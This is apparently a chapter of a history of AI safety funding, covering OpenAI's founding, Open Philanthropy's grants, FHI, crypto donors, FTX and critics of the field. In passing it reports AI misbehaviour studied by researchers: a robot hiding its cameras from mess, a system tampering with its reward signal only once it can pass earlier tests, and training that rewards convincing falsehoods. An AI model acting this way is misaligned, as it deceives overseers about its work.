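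Musk's distrust of Google was partly personal. Musk says he used to stay with Google's co-founder Larry Page in Palo Alto and argue with him about AI safety late into the night. According to press reports quoted in the discussion under the emails, Page looked forward to people merging with machines and to many kinds of intelligence competing until the best won. He called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans, which Musk later described as "the last straw". But Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates that quarrel to 2013. If he is right, Google's purchase of DeepMind the following January may have been the more immediate reason for Musk to act.

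Musk feared DeepMind, though he had been one of its investors. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Some readers of the emails found this odd, because Demis Hassabis appeared to have quite ordinary humanist values. One suspected that Musk would have found some other reason to build AI himself. The emails are not enough to tell whether he would have. But two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told him in 2017 that they also worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship".

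When Brockman drafted the announcement of OpenAI, Musk objected that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The $1 billion was about 300 times what the field of AI safety spent in 2015. Musk put in $38 million in OpenAI's first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

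OpenAI was founded partly to make AI safer. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits. OpenAI had offered each of them $175,000 a year, and the next day it added $100,000 in return for a promise to ignore other offers.

### Would an open laboratory make AI safer?

OpenAI planned to publish its research and distribute AI broadly. Altman compared this to human society, where most people are good and can together contain the few who are not. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. But nobody could counter a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, he argued, if it went wrong or a "Dr. Evil" got hold of it.

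The blogger Scott Alexander quoted and attacked this argument within a week of the launch in his essay *Should AI Be Open*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also carried. He thought Altman was treating a superintelligence like a microwave oven, something a person would simply "use". In his view, the hard part was controlling it at all, and if even Dr. Evil managed that, the main problem would be solved. He also worried that machines might go from human level to far beyond it in a few days, and that a safe machine might take longer to build than an unsafe one. In that case, if everyone had the same published research, a careless team with enough computers could switch its machine on while a careful team was still testing, and there would be no crowd of equal AIs to restrain it.

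Bostrom reached a more mixed conclusion in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development. He expected publication to be mostly beneficial in the short run. In the long run, he thought it could narrow the gap between competing developers, and a developer with a small lead can hardly pause for safety work without losing that lead. He favoured openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals and plans.

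Altman was mainly worried about misuse and monopoly, while Alexander was worried about accidents, so each could be right about the danger he had in mind. For Altman's balance of power to work, progress must be gradual and defence must be about as easy as attack. The second condition is doubtful for something like an engineered plague, which other AIs could not undo once somebody had released it. A balance between AIs is also little use if nobody can control any of them. Alexander's case depends on a very fast transition, for which there was no direct evidence in 2015.

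OpenAI's founders soon conceded part of the argument in private. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded them an email from someone who cited Alexander's essay and thought OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought publishing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." That March, Brockman wrote in a statement prepared for *Wired* that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology in the longer term, but he did not mention recruitment.

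This answered the objection to publishing but not the one to starting another laboratory. OpenAI gave Google a new competitor, and Musk wanted it to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. One reader of the emails argued that people should accept that AI will come but refuse to hasten it. Google would have had competitors without OpenAI, since Facebook and Baidu were already investing heavily, but neither company had set out to beat Google to human-level AI because it feared what Google would do with it.

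In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants drew up 23 principles for AI. One is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and another is that catastrophic and existential risks should be planned for in proportion to their expected impact. The principles were much more explicit than the 2015 open letter but, like it, were not binding. By that summer OpenAI's leaders were discussing how to raise enough money to keep up with Google.

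### Safety researchers inside the companies

The companies also began to produce their own safety research. In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described the subject in terms familiar to machine learning engineers. Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover its own cameras so that it sees no mess. It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket as an experiment, or use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. It also cannot ask its owner about every object it finds. None of these problems requires superintelligence, so researchers could study them on existing systems.

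Two of the six had ties to the institutes. Amodei, then at Google Brain, had advised GiveWell and sat on FLI's review panel, and Paul Christiano of Berkeley had worked on AI Impacts. By March 2017 both were at OpenAI. Jan Leike went from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to DeepMind and later to OpenAI, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, joined DeepMind. AI Impacts reported that several key researchers left MIRI, FLI and FHI for DeepMind or OpenAI in 2016.

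The teams they joined were tiny at the end of 2016. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, while OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. These figures come from conversations rather than from the companies. MIRI was still the largest technical group. Seb Farquhar thought the field needed more senior researchers to take up the "Concrete Problems" agenda.

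Farquhar assumed that each researcher cost $300,000. At that rate, the developers' safety budget for 2016 would pay for 5.3 researchers, which looks a little high because most of DeepMind's team joined at the end of that year. Farquhar warned that company salaries made spending grow faster than the amount of work.

OpenAI's own pay supports his claim. In February 2016 it was offering new researchers $175,000 plus a target bonus of $125,000, a total of $300,000 before overheads or computing. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had put the full cost of a researcher at about £70,000 a year. OpenAI's competitors paid even more. Brockman reported that Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares each year. The institutes could not match such offers, so their researchers had to be willing to give up a great deal of money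 to stay.

But Farquhar also allowed that a researcher might be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere, in which case the extra money was well spent. The best evidence for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that Christiano and Leike helped to create after their time at FHI, as Ough recounts. People choose the better of two attempts at a task. A program learns from many such choices to predict which attempts people will prefer, and the AI system is then trained to produce attempts that the program rates highly. Nobody has to write down the objective, which Stuart Russell had identified as the hard part. Every major large language model now relies on the method.

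It also has the weakness Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012, that a system rewarded for convincing people might learn to produce convincing falsehoods. Because it made language models much more useful to customers, it probably sped up the industry as well as making its products better behaved. Researchers inside companies could get their ideas adopted more widely than researchers at institutes could, but they could not limit the effects of their work to safety.

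Their influence on company decisions is harder to judge. In January 2018 members of OpenAI's safety team objected to a plan to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency. Altman consulted the rest of the staff, and OpenAI had dropped the plan by March. Musk had also refused to support it, so the team's objection may not have been decisive.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid over three years and not restricted to safety research. Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) stresses that the grant was not an investment and gave the foundation no shares. The grant was 25 times what Open Philanthropy had given to FLI's grant competition, and the annual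 payment of $10 million was nearly as much as Farquhar expected the whole AI safety field to spend that year.

OpenAI had asked for money only for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed the larger grant because it wanted a close relationship with a leading developer. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best combined top researchers, advances in AI and an explicit aim of building transformative systems. Such organisations, it believed, could give safety researchers a place to work, make the subject respectable and influence policy if powerful AI arrived soon. It also thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that studied only the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment and future policy problems.

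The foundation at first disagreed with OpenAI about distributing AI broadly, because it thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. OpenAI later said it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, so by 2017 the foundation knew of no clear disagreement.

The most obvious objection is that the grant paid for the wrong work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI, so if OpenAI spent the grant like the rest of its budget, most of it went towards making systems more capable. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, as Karnofsky has accepted. A grant only for safety research would have avoided much of this problem, but it might not have come with a board seat.

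Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway. It already had wealthy backers, and without Open Philanthropy it might have turned to commercial investors sooner. This is plausible, since $10 million a year was small compared with DeepMind's operating expenses, which were around $250 million in 2016 according to an email by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. But if OpenAI could easily do without the money, a threat to withdraw it would have had little force, and any influence would have had to come from Karnofsky's vote and his ability to persuade.

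The personal ties were also unusually close. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all this. It also said that it relied largely on its technical advisers, including these two, for its view that OpenAI was a leading developer. It had also talked to other laboratories and safety organisations, and few people now would dispute that it judged OpenAI's importance correctly. But the two had an obvious interest in the separate question of whether OpenAI was a good recipient of charity.

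### Who would control OpenAI

A few months after the grant, OpenAI's leaders decided that a non-profit might not be able to raise enough money. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that ideas about neural networks from the early days of AI had been right and had needed only modern hardware. If computing power was the obstacle, a laboratory financed by donations would lose to competitors with more money. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used for such work.

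The founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company and quarrelled over who would run it. Brockman reported that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 per cent. Musk proposed to appoint four directors while the other three founders held three seats, which would give him control at first. He expected his share of the votes to fall to a quarter as the board grew to 16.

Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent a dictatorship by whoever controlled AGI, and warned that the proposed company would give him the means to become that dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, because they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The founders agreed to keep the non-profit.

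During this dispute, Altman told Musk's associate Shivon Zilis that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a company and might give substantially more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything. The account is third-hand, but it is one of the few public signs of how Karnofsky used his position, since much of what happens on a board is confidential.

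In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He and Karpathy thought that only Tesla could pay for a serious attempt to compete. Musk left OpenAI's board in February. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit's board. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. Only directors without a financial stake could vote when the interests of investors and the mission conflicted. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

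Karnofsky was on the board when this happened. No public record shows whether he could not prevent the change or thought these safeguards were good enough.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the non-profit purpose he had paid for. He had told Altman in 2022 that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation made it "a bait and switch". In its defence, OpenAI pointed to an email of November 2015 in which Musk had suggested setting up OpenAI as an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion (Associated Press, 2026).

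On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. The jury applied a three-year time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) explains that the jury also did not need to consider whether Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had helped, or whether Musk had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business, as OpenAI argued in response. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

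### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, by then in charge of research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. They intended to study safety on the most advanced models, which meant building such models themselves. Altman had reasoned similarly in 2015 that somebody was going to build powerful AI, so cautious people should be among the first. Anthropic was also open to the same objection as OpenAI, that it gave the leading developers one more competitor.

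Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic, as he had in DeepMind a decade earlier. Anthropic's founders already took the danger of AI seriously, so his money was unlikely to change their views, but it could help them stay independent of less cautious backers.

Anthropic's founding also affected Open Philanthropy's place at OpenAI. Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei in August 2017, so he was now a director of OpenAI while his wife helped to run Anthropic. He left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined it the same year. According to a biographical article, *Holden Karnofsky*, he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its own rules for managing the risks of more powerful models.

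## Large donors and the growth of university centres, 2015 to 2022

Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to the institutes that studied AI risk, and it also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its grants helped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford grow to about 40 staff and paid for a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. In 2021 and 2022, several donors with cryptocurrency wealth added hundreds of millions of dollars. Sam Bankman-Fried, the most ambitious of them, opened a fund and lost his fortune nine months later.

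### How Open Philanthropy came to choose AI

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called AI risk "highly important and worthy of investment", largely because of the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter. But it ranked biosecurity first, a large and complex field for which it wanted to hire a specialist. It placed AI in a second group, with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Its main doubt about AI was whether anything worth funding remained after Elon Musk's $10 million.

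The Future of Life Institute's grant competition removed much of that doubt by drawing more good proposals than Musk's money could fund. In September, Karnofsky (2015) reported in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* that the foundation had raised AI's priority. He thought the staff had spent too much time on their $1.2 million grant to the competition and too little on the search for a biosecurity specialist. But the field was growing so fast that AI might now need a specialist too.

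In 2012, Holden Karnofsky took the silence of computer scientists as a sign that they had strong arguments against the Singularity Institute. He later changed his mind, and Open Philanthropy published his account of why. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends who worked in machine learning gave him the impression that their colleagues had no particular objection, but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before it was published, found much the same arguments that the institute had made for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a real problem, the published criticisms seemed weak, and no researcher used Karnofsky's own argument about "tool AI". The conference convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had suspected did not exist. He decided that no academic field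 had the expertise he had been waiting to hear from.

His second lesson, which is more open to question, was to give more weight in future to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. They had focused on AI early, but that is one success, and Open Philanthropy was about to become the main funder of many of the people whose judgement it was trusting.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

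Karnofsky made the full case in May 2016, when Open Philanthropy was still closely tied to GiveWell. Open Philanthropy judged every cause by how much was at stake, how little others were doing, and whether more money could help.

He began his case for the importance of AI with "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, though he was highly confident only that it was at least 1 per cent. Such AI could cause a global catastrophe if a tyrant or terrorist misused it, or if a capable system pursued a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely. But he judged the stakes larger than in any American policy issue the foundation had studied, even after dividing them by ten to allow for the chance that transformative AI would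 not arrive within 20 years. He gave job losses a lower priority because they would probably come gradually, do less extreme harm and attract more attention from others.

The argument that AI risk was neglected was that few of the many people studying AI worked on its risks, and the rest had little professional reason to start. The few organisations that did study the risks had little contact with mainstream researchers. Musk, the only other large private donor that Karnofsky knew of, was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

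Karnofsky's biggest doubt had been tractability, because he used to think future AI would be so different that current technical work would be irrelevant. That objection is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some problems were ready for study. For example, a system might start tampering with its reward signal only once it was sophisticated and had access to the outside world, so it could pass every earlier test. He added that funding this research would increase the number of people able to help later, even if the research itself proved useless.

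That last argument is a little too convenient, because it would justify funding almost any young field. Karnofsky limited it by requiring that the work itself be plausibly useful. His evidence of support among experts was also thin. The staff spoke with 25 of the 35 AI researchers they approached. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people who were probably sceptical declined to talk.

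Karnofsky admitted most of this. His reservations included the danger of an "echo chamber" and the possibility that AI companies would do all the useful work themselves. He still thought a foundation like his should take large risks, and he committed more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause that year. He expected money to follow later, since few grants were ready to make.

### The university centres

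The new money reached universities within months, although Open Philanthropy did not supply all of it.

| Centre | Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | European Research Council | €2m | around 2015 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust | £10m | 2016 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $5.6m over five years | 2016 |
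| FHI, Oxford | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 |
| FHI, Oxford | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3m over three years | 2018 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $11m over five years | 2021 |

Academic funders had become more willing to pay for this work. The European Research Council, which had turned down an earlier bid from Oxford and Cambridge, now funded FHI to study decision-making under deep uncertainty, where the usual advice to take precautions helps little. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded a Cambridge centre on the future of AI with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The Templeton World Charity Foundation was already helping the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to expand, so Cambridge depended much less on Open Philanthropy than Oxford and Berkeley did.

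Russell's Berkeley centre continued his work on machines that learn what people want instead of following a fixed objective. It also met one of Karnofsky's aims, to have leading AI researchers, not only philosophers and outsiders, working on the risks.

FHI changed the most. In the eleven years to 2016, its main funders gave it about £4.2 million. The 2018 award was worth up to three times as much, and the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest gift in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI set up a biosafety team, a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for up to eight graduate students. The Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe had started in 2017 partly with Open Philanthropy's money, became FHI's largest team, and by October 2019 the institute had no room for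 more desks.

Sandberg describes the foundation's money as unrestricted and says it left FHI free to expand as it thought best. That description fits the 2017 grant, which was for general support, better than the 2018 grant. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* shows that the largest parts of the 2018 award were for the young researchers' programme, biosecurity and AI governance. FHI probably wanted to do all of these anyway, so the restrictions may have limited its freedom only a little, but they did affect how much of the money it could use.

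### Why FHI could not spend its largest grant

The £13.3 million was a maximum. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, committed £6 million at the start and set the rest aside for recruiting staff. By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last updated the figure, it had committed $12.25 million (£9.4 million at about $1.30 to the pound), so roughly £4 million remained uncommitted.

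FHI could not hire anyone by itself, because its staff were university employees and the Faculty of Philosophy handled their appointments. Sandberg writes that the faculty had too few administrators to process so many appointments, and that in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. The freeze fell in the second half of the three-year grant, which began in July 2018. FHI received the grant money only when it hired, so it could not draw on the grant during the freeze.

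Even small grants could be slow to reach FHI. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took the work of reading and writing 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. One of FHI's administrators named that amount of work "the Oxford". Open Philanthropy sent at least one later grant, $400,000 for FHI's administration, through a charity outside the university.

This is FHI's side of the dispute, and the philosophy faculty may have had reasons to be wary of an institute growing so quickly on one donor's money. Several lead researchers and many junior ones left as a result of the dispute. The Governance of AI Program moved out of Oxford in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI was no longer short of money, as it had been ten years earlier, but was now held back by the university that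 gave it its standing.

### Tallinn's grants and Buterin's coins

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million of his money, which reached it through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity co-founded by Andrew Critch. A changing group of assessors, rather than a permanent committee, reads the applications and recommends grants. Tallinn publishes his priorities, but the assessors may depart from them.

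In 2020 Tallinn pledged to give, each year for five years, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, which made the minimum $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports grants of $22 million for that year. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reports $23 million for 2022, when the minimum was $19.9 million.

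Some of this money moved very quickly. In January 2022 Tallinn gave the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and several others their own budgets to distribute. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) told his blog readers that he had $200,000 to give to charities of his choice, ideally ones that would help civilisation survive, and invited applications.

A much larger gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency with a headline value of $665 million. FLI had spent about $0.5 million in 2020. The anonymous creator of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent Buterin half of all the coins in August 2020, trusting him not to sell them. Buterin began giving them away in May 2021, along with other joke coins he held.

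FLI could not sell that many coins at the quoted price. Fortune (2021) reported that the price of Shiba Inu fell by 33 per cent when Buterin donated a tenth of the available coins to a fund for COVID relief in India. Two other coins he donated, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell by 44 and 57 per cent. If FLI's holdings lost between a third and 57 per cent of their headline value before it could sell them, the gift raised between $290 million and $450 million. This range is rough because prices kept moving and the result depended on when FLI sold. Even the lower figure is more than Open Philanthropy gave to all its causes in a typical year in the late 2010s. After the gift, FLI could do without regular donors, and in 2025 it still raised little money and covered most of its spending from funds that it treats as an endowment.

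### The FTX Future Fund

80,000 Hours recalled in 2021 that for some years no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had joined effective altruism. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, looked like such a donor. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year, and as much as $1 billion if it found enough good projects. Nick Beckstead, who had handled the 2018 grant to FHI for Open Philanthropy, ran the fund.

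By September the fund had committed about $160 million. Around $32 million of this was for AI safety by the end of August, more than Tallinn gave to all causes that year. The fund probably never paid some of those AI safety grants in full. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed.

The effect on grantees depended on when their payments were due. Those who received their money in the spring could mostly carry on. Many who received it after 11 August, in the three months before the bankruptcy, had to return it, even if they had already hired people or given up other jobs. Others were still waiting for some or all of their money. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, for example, had a $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics and biological weapons from another Bankman-Fried foundation, Building a Stronger Future. It had received the first instalment in February, but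 Fortune (2022) reported that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold.

The larger loss was money that the field had expected but not yet received. Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, estimate that expected funding for work on the long-run future fell by possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Organisations had planned around that money, so losing it hurt even those that had received nothing from FTX.

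Open Philanthropy could not quickly fill the gap because, according to Skoglund and Jona, by September 2023 its AI teams had money to give but too few people to assess the applications. Only one grantmaker there worked mainly on technical AI safety.

### Dependence on a few donors

The best published figures for estimating the largest donor's share are from 2019. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) gives spending by cause, based mainly on Open Philanthropy's average grants from 2017 to 2019.

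| Area | Spending in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $41m |
| Risks from AI | $40m |
| Effective altruism, rationality and choosing between causes | $26m |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $11m |
| Other work on the long-run future | $1.8m |
| Total | about $120m |

Open Philanthropy gave $90 million of this, or 75 per cent, and other donors gave about $30 million. The $30 million is a guess based on a rough count of medium-sized donors. If they gave twice as much, the foundation's share was 60 per cent, and if they gave half as much, it was 86 per cent. The figures also exclude donors outside effective altruism, such as governments and the Leverhulme Trust, so the foundation's share of all relevant research was lower, especially in biosecurity. But Open Philanthropy was probably the source of most of the money that an institute working explicitly on existential risk could hope to raise.

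Supporters of this arrangement can point to its speed. Three years after Karnofsky said he wanted to work on AI risk, FHI was awarded more than its income for the previous decade. A committee of academics would hardly have given a philosophy institute so much for such speculative work. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few people, including Karnofsky, great influence over its choices because it expected to do most of its good through a few unusual bets that a larger group might reject. It could also support projects it doubted. In 2016 it gave FLI $100,000 for general support, although it thought one of the institute's main plans, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, was unlikely to change much.

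The same arrangement made the field depend on the opinions of very few people. Karnofsky's doubts kept the foundation's money out of AI until 2015, and the money came in because he changed his mind. If he was right in 2016, the field had lost several years because one person had misread experts' silence. If there had been ten donors of that size, one would probably have funded the field sooner.

There is also some evidence that the concentration of funding narrowed the questions people could afford to study. In a 2020 survey, leaders in effective altruism thought that about a tenth of the movement's resources should go to broad work on the long-run future, such as improving how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours estimated that such work received at most 1 per cent. Open Philanthropy did not fund it, and 80,000 Hours knew of no other donor in the movement who gave it more than $1 million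 a year. Fewer than 100 people were trying to work on it.

This does not prove that the foundation was wrong, since the survey asked a small group that was close to it, and broad work of this kind is hard to evaluate. But in a field with several large donors, a topic that one of them rejects can still find support elsewhere, whereas here one foundation's decision left almost no funding for this work. Young researchers who needed a salary could see this and had good reason to choose AI or biosecurity instead.

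Karnofsky's views on regulation could also have kept money from policy research. In 2016 he thought that government regulation of AI would probably do harm at that stage, and he worried that people paid to study misuse would be tempted to exaggerate it. The foundation still helped to pay for Dafoe's governance programme a year later, though it had a large say in who worked on the subject.

In early 2022 the field seemed to have found more large donors, who would have reduced the dependence, but their money was all exposed to the cryptocurrency market. Tallinn had tied his pledge to the price of ether, Buterin had given joke cryptocurrencies, and Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on a cryptocurrency exchange. Because a single market crash could hit all three, their money was not much safer than money from one donor.

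## How outside scholars and critics described the community, 2020 to 2026

By the early 2020s, existential risk research had enough money and influence that other scholars took an interest in the people doing it. Social scientists at Princeton examined how the AI safety community recruited members and produced knowledge. Two researchers in the field argued that its founders had built their own ethics into the definition of the problem. Other critics traced the field's ideas to eugenics, or argued that warnings of extinction helped the companies building AI.

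### The AI safety community as an "epistemic community"

Shazeda Ahmed had been meeting members of this community since graduate school at Berkeley, and thought of them as tightly knit but outside the mainstream. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried began giving them large sums, and Ahmed expected the money to make them much more influential (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton first looked at who received grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Some were computer science professors who used the money to take a term off teaching, without asking what the donor believed.

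Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call the people they studied an "epistemic community", a group with clear shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities:

- Forums and career advice, which bring people in. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find the forums, choose a career in AI safety and end up building language models at a company.
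- Forecasting, which turns guesses about advanced AI into numbers that outsiders can quote.
- Research papers. Members post many of these on forums without peer review and build on one another's work quickly, because they believe the matter is urgent, as Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*.
- Prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the funder has chosen.

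Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to spread the community's ideas. Ahmed found that most had studied computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, while some had studied philosophy or physics. Ahmed also found that they had read the same few books by Bostrom, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill.

Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only one community in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety researchers are more insular than economists or the AI ethics researchers who criticise them. They started from FTX's grants, which probably led them to the best-connected groups. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose authors reviewed one another's work. The editors told Hendrix that computing conferences had been reluctant to accept papers about power. Even so, relying on fellow contributors for review is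 an awkward weakness in a study of people whose own research often goes unreviewed.

The group of 2015 only partly fits the definition of an epistemic community. The staff of FHI and MIRI and the charities around them shared the belief that preventing extinction mattered more than almost anything else. LessWrong, 80,000 Hours, the surveys of AI researchers and FLI's grant competition were early versions of the four activities. But the institutes did not share a method. MIRI worked on mathematical proofs, FHI mostly on philosophical arguments, and CSER wanted natural scientists. The guests at the Puerto Rico conference did not fit the definition at all, since they included people who thought the danger was mostly a Hollywood invention. The term fits two or three institutes in 2015 and fits the larger movement of 2022 much better.

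*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. One person classified this small pilot sample, and the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28 per cent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests a reason for the lack of checks: researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, so they avoided academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

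### *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk* at the end of 2021. They argued that the field rested on three beliefs, which they called the "techno-utopian approach": transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best future is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Strong longtermism is the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future.

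Cremer and Kemp began with the definition of existential risk. In 2013 Bostrom extended it to cover any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Ord's later definition refers only to the destruction of humanity's "potential" and leaves people to work out what that potential is once they are safe. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can identify threats to our potential without first deciding what it is. They preferred Bostrom's version in one respect, because readers can see its values and reject them.

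Cremer and Kemp also argued that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp considered it risky to rely on a single contested view for research that affects everyone, though they did not claim that an unusual view is wrong. A field built on any other moral theory would face the same objection, since philosophers agree on none.

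The people who hold these beliefs are also unusually powerful. They work mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and their donors include billionaires, some of whom advise the institutes. By 2021 their ideas had appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and the British prime minister had cited Ord. Cremer and Kemp pointed to this influence to answer the objection that scholars are only exploring ideas and need not represent anyone.

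Cremer and Kemp then argued that the field's values distort its advice. Ord ranked AI as the greatest risk but recommended research into making it safe, not a halt or a delay. Researchers were much more willing to stop dangerous experiments on viruses. Cremer and Kemp suspected this was because techno-utopians want advanced AI and have no use for deadlier viruses. But it is also easier to stop a few laboratories, many of them publicly funded, than an industry with huge commercial demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, as committed a transhumanist as anyone in the field, later became one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI, so the field's values evidently did not determine its advice.

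Cremer and Kemp's criticism of how the field studies risk is stronger. Researchers tend to take hazards one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying may be fairly safe in itself, but if a war or an eruption stopped it for long, temperatures would jump just when people were least able to cope. A researcher who asks only whether the spraying is an existential risk will miss this. Cremer and Kemp also complained that AI got priority because its dangers were too speculative to rule out. That objection has weakened since 2021, and Navaie can now cite experiments on deceptive behaviour in real systems.

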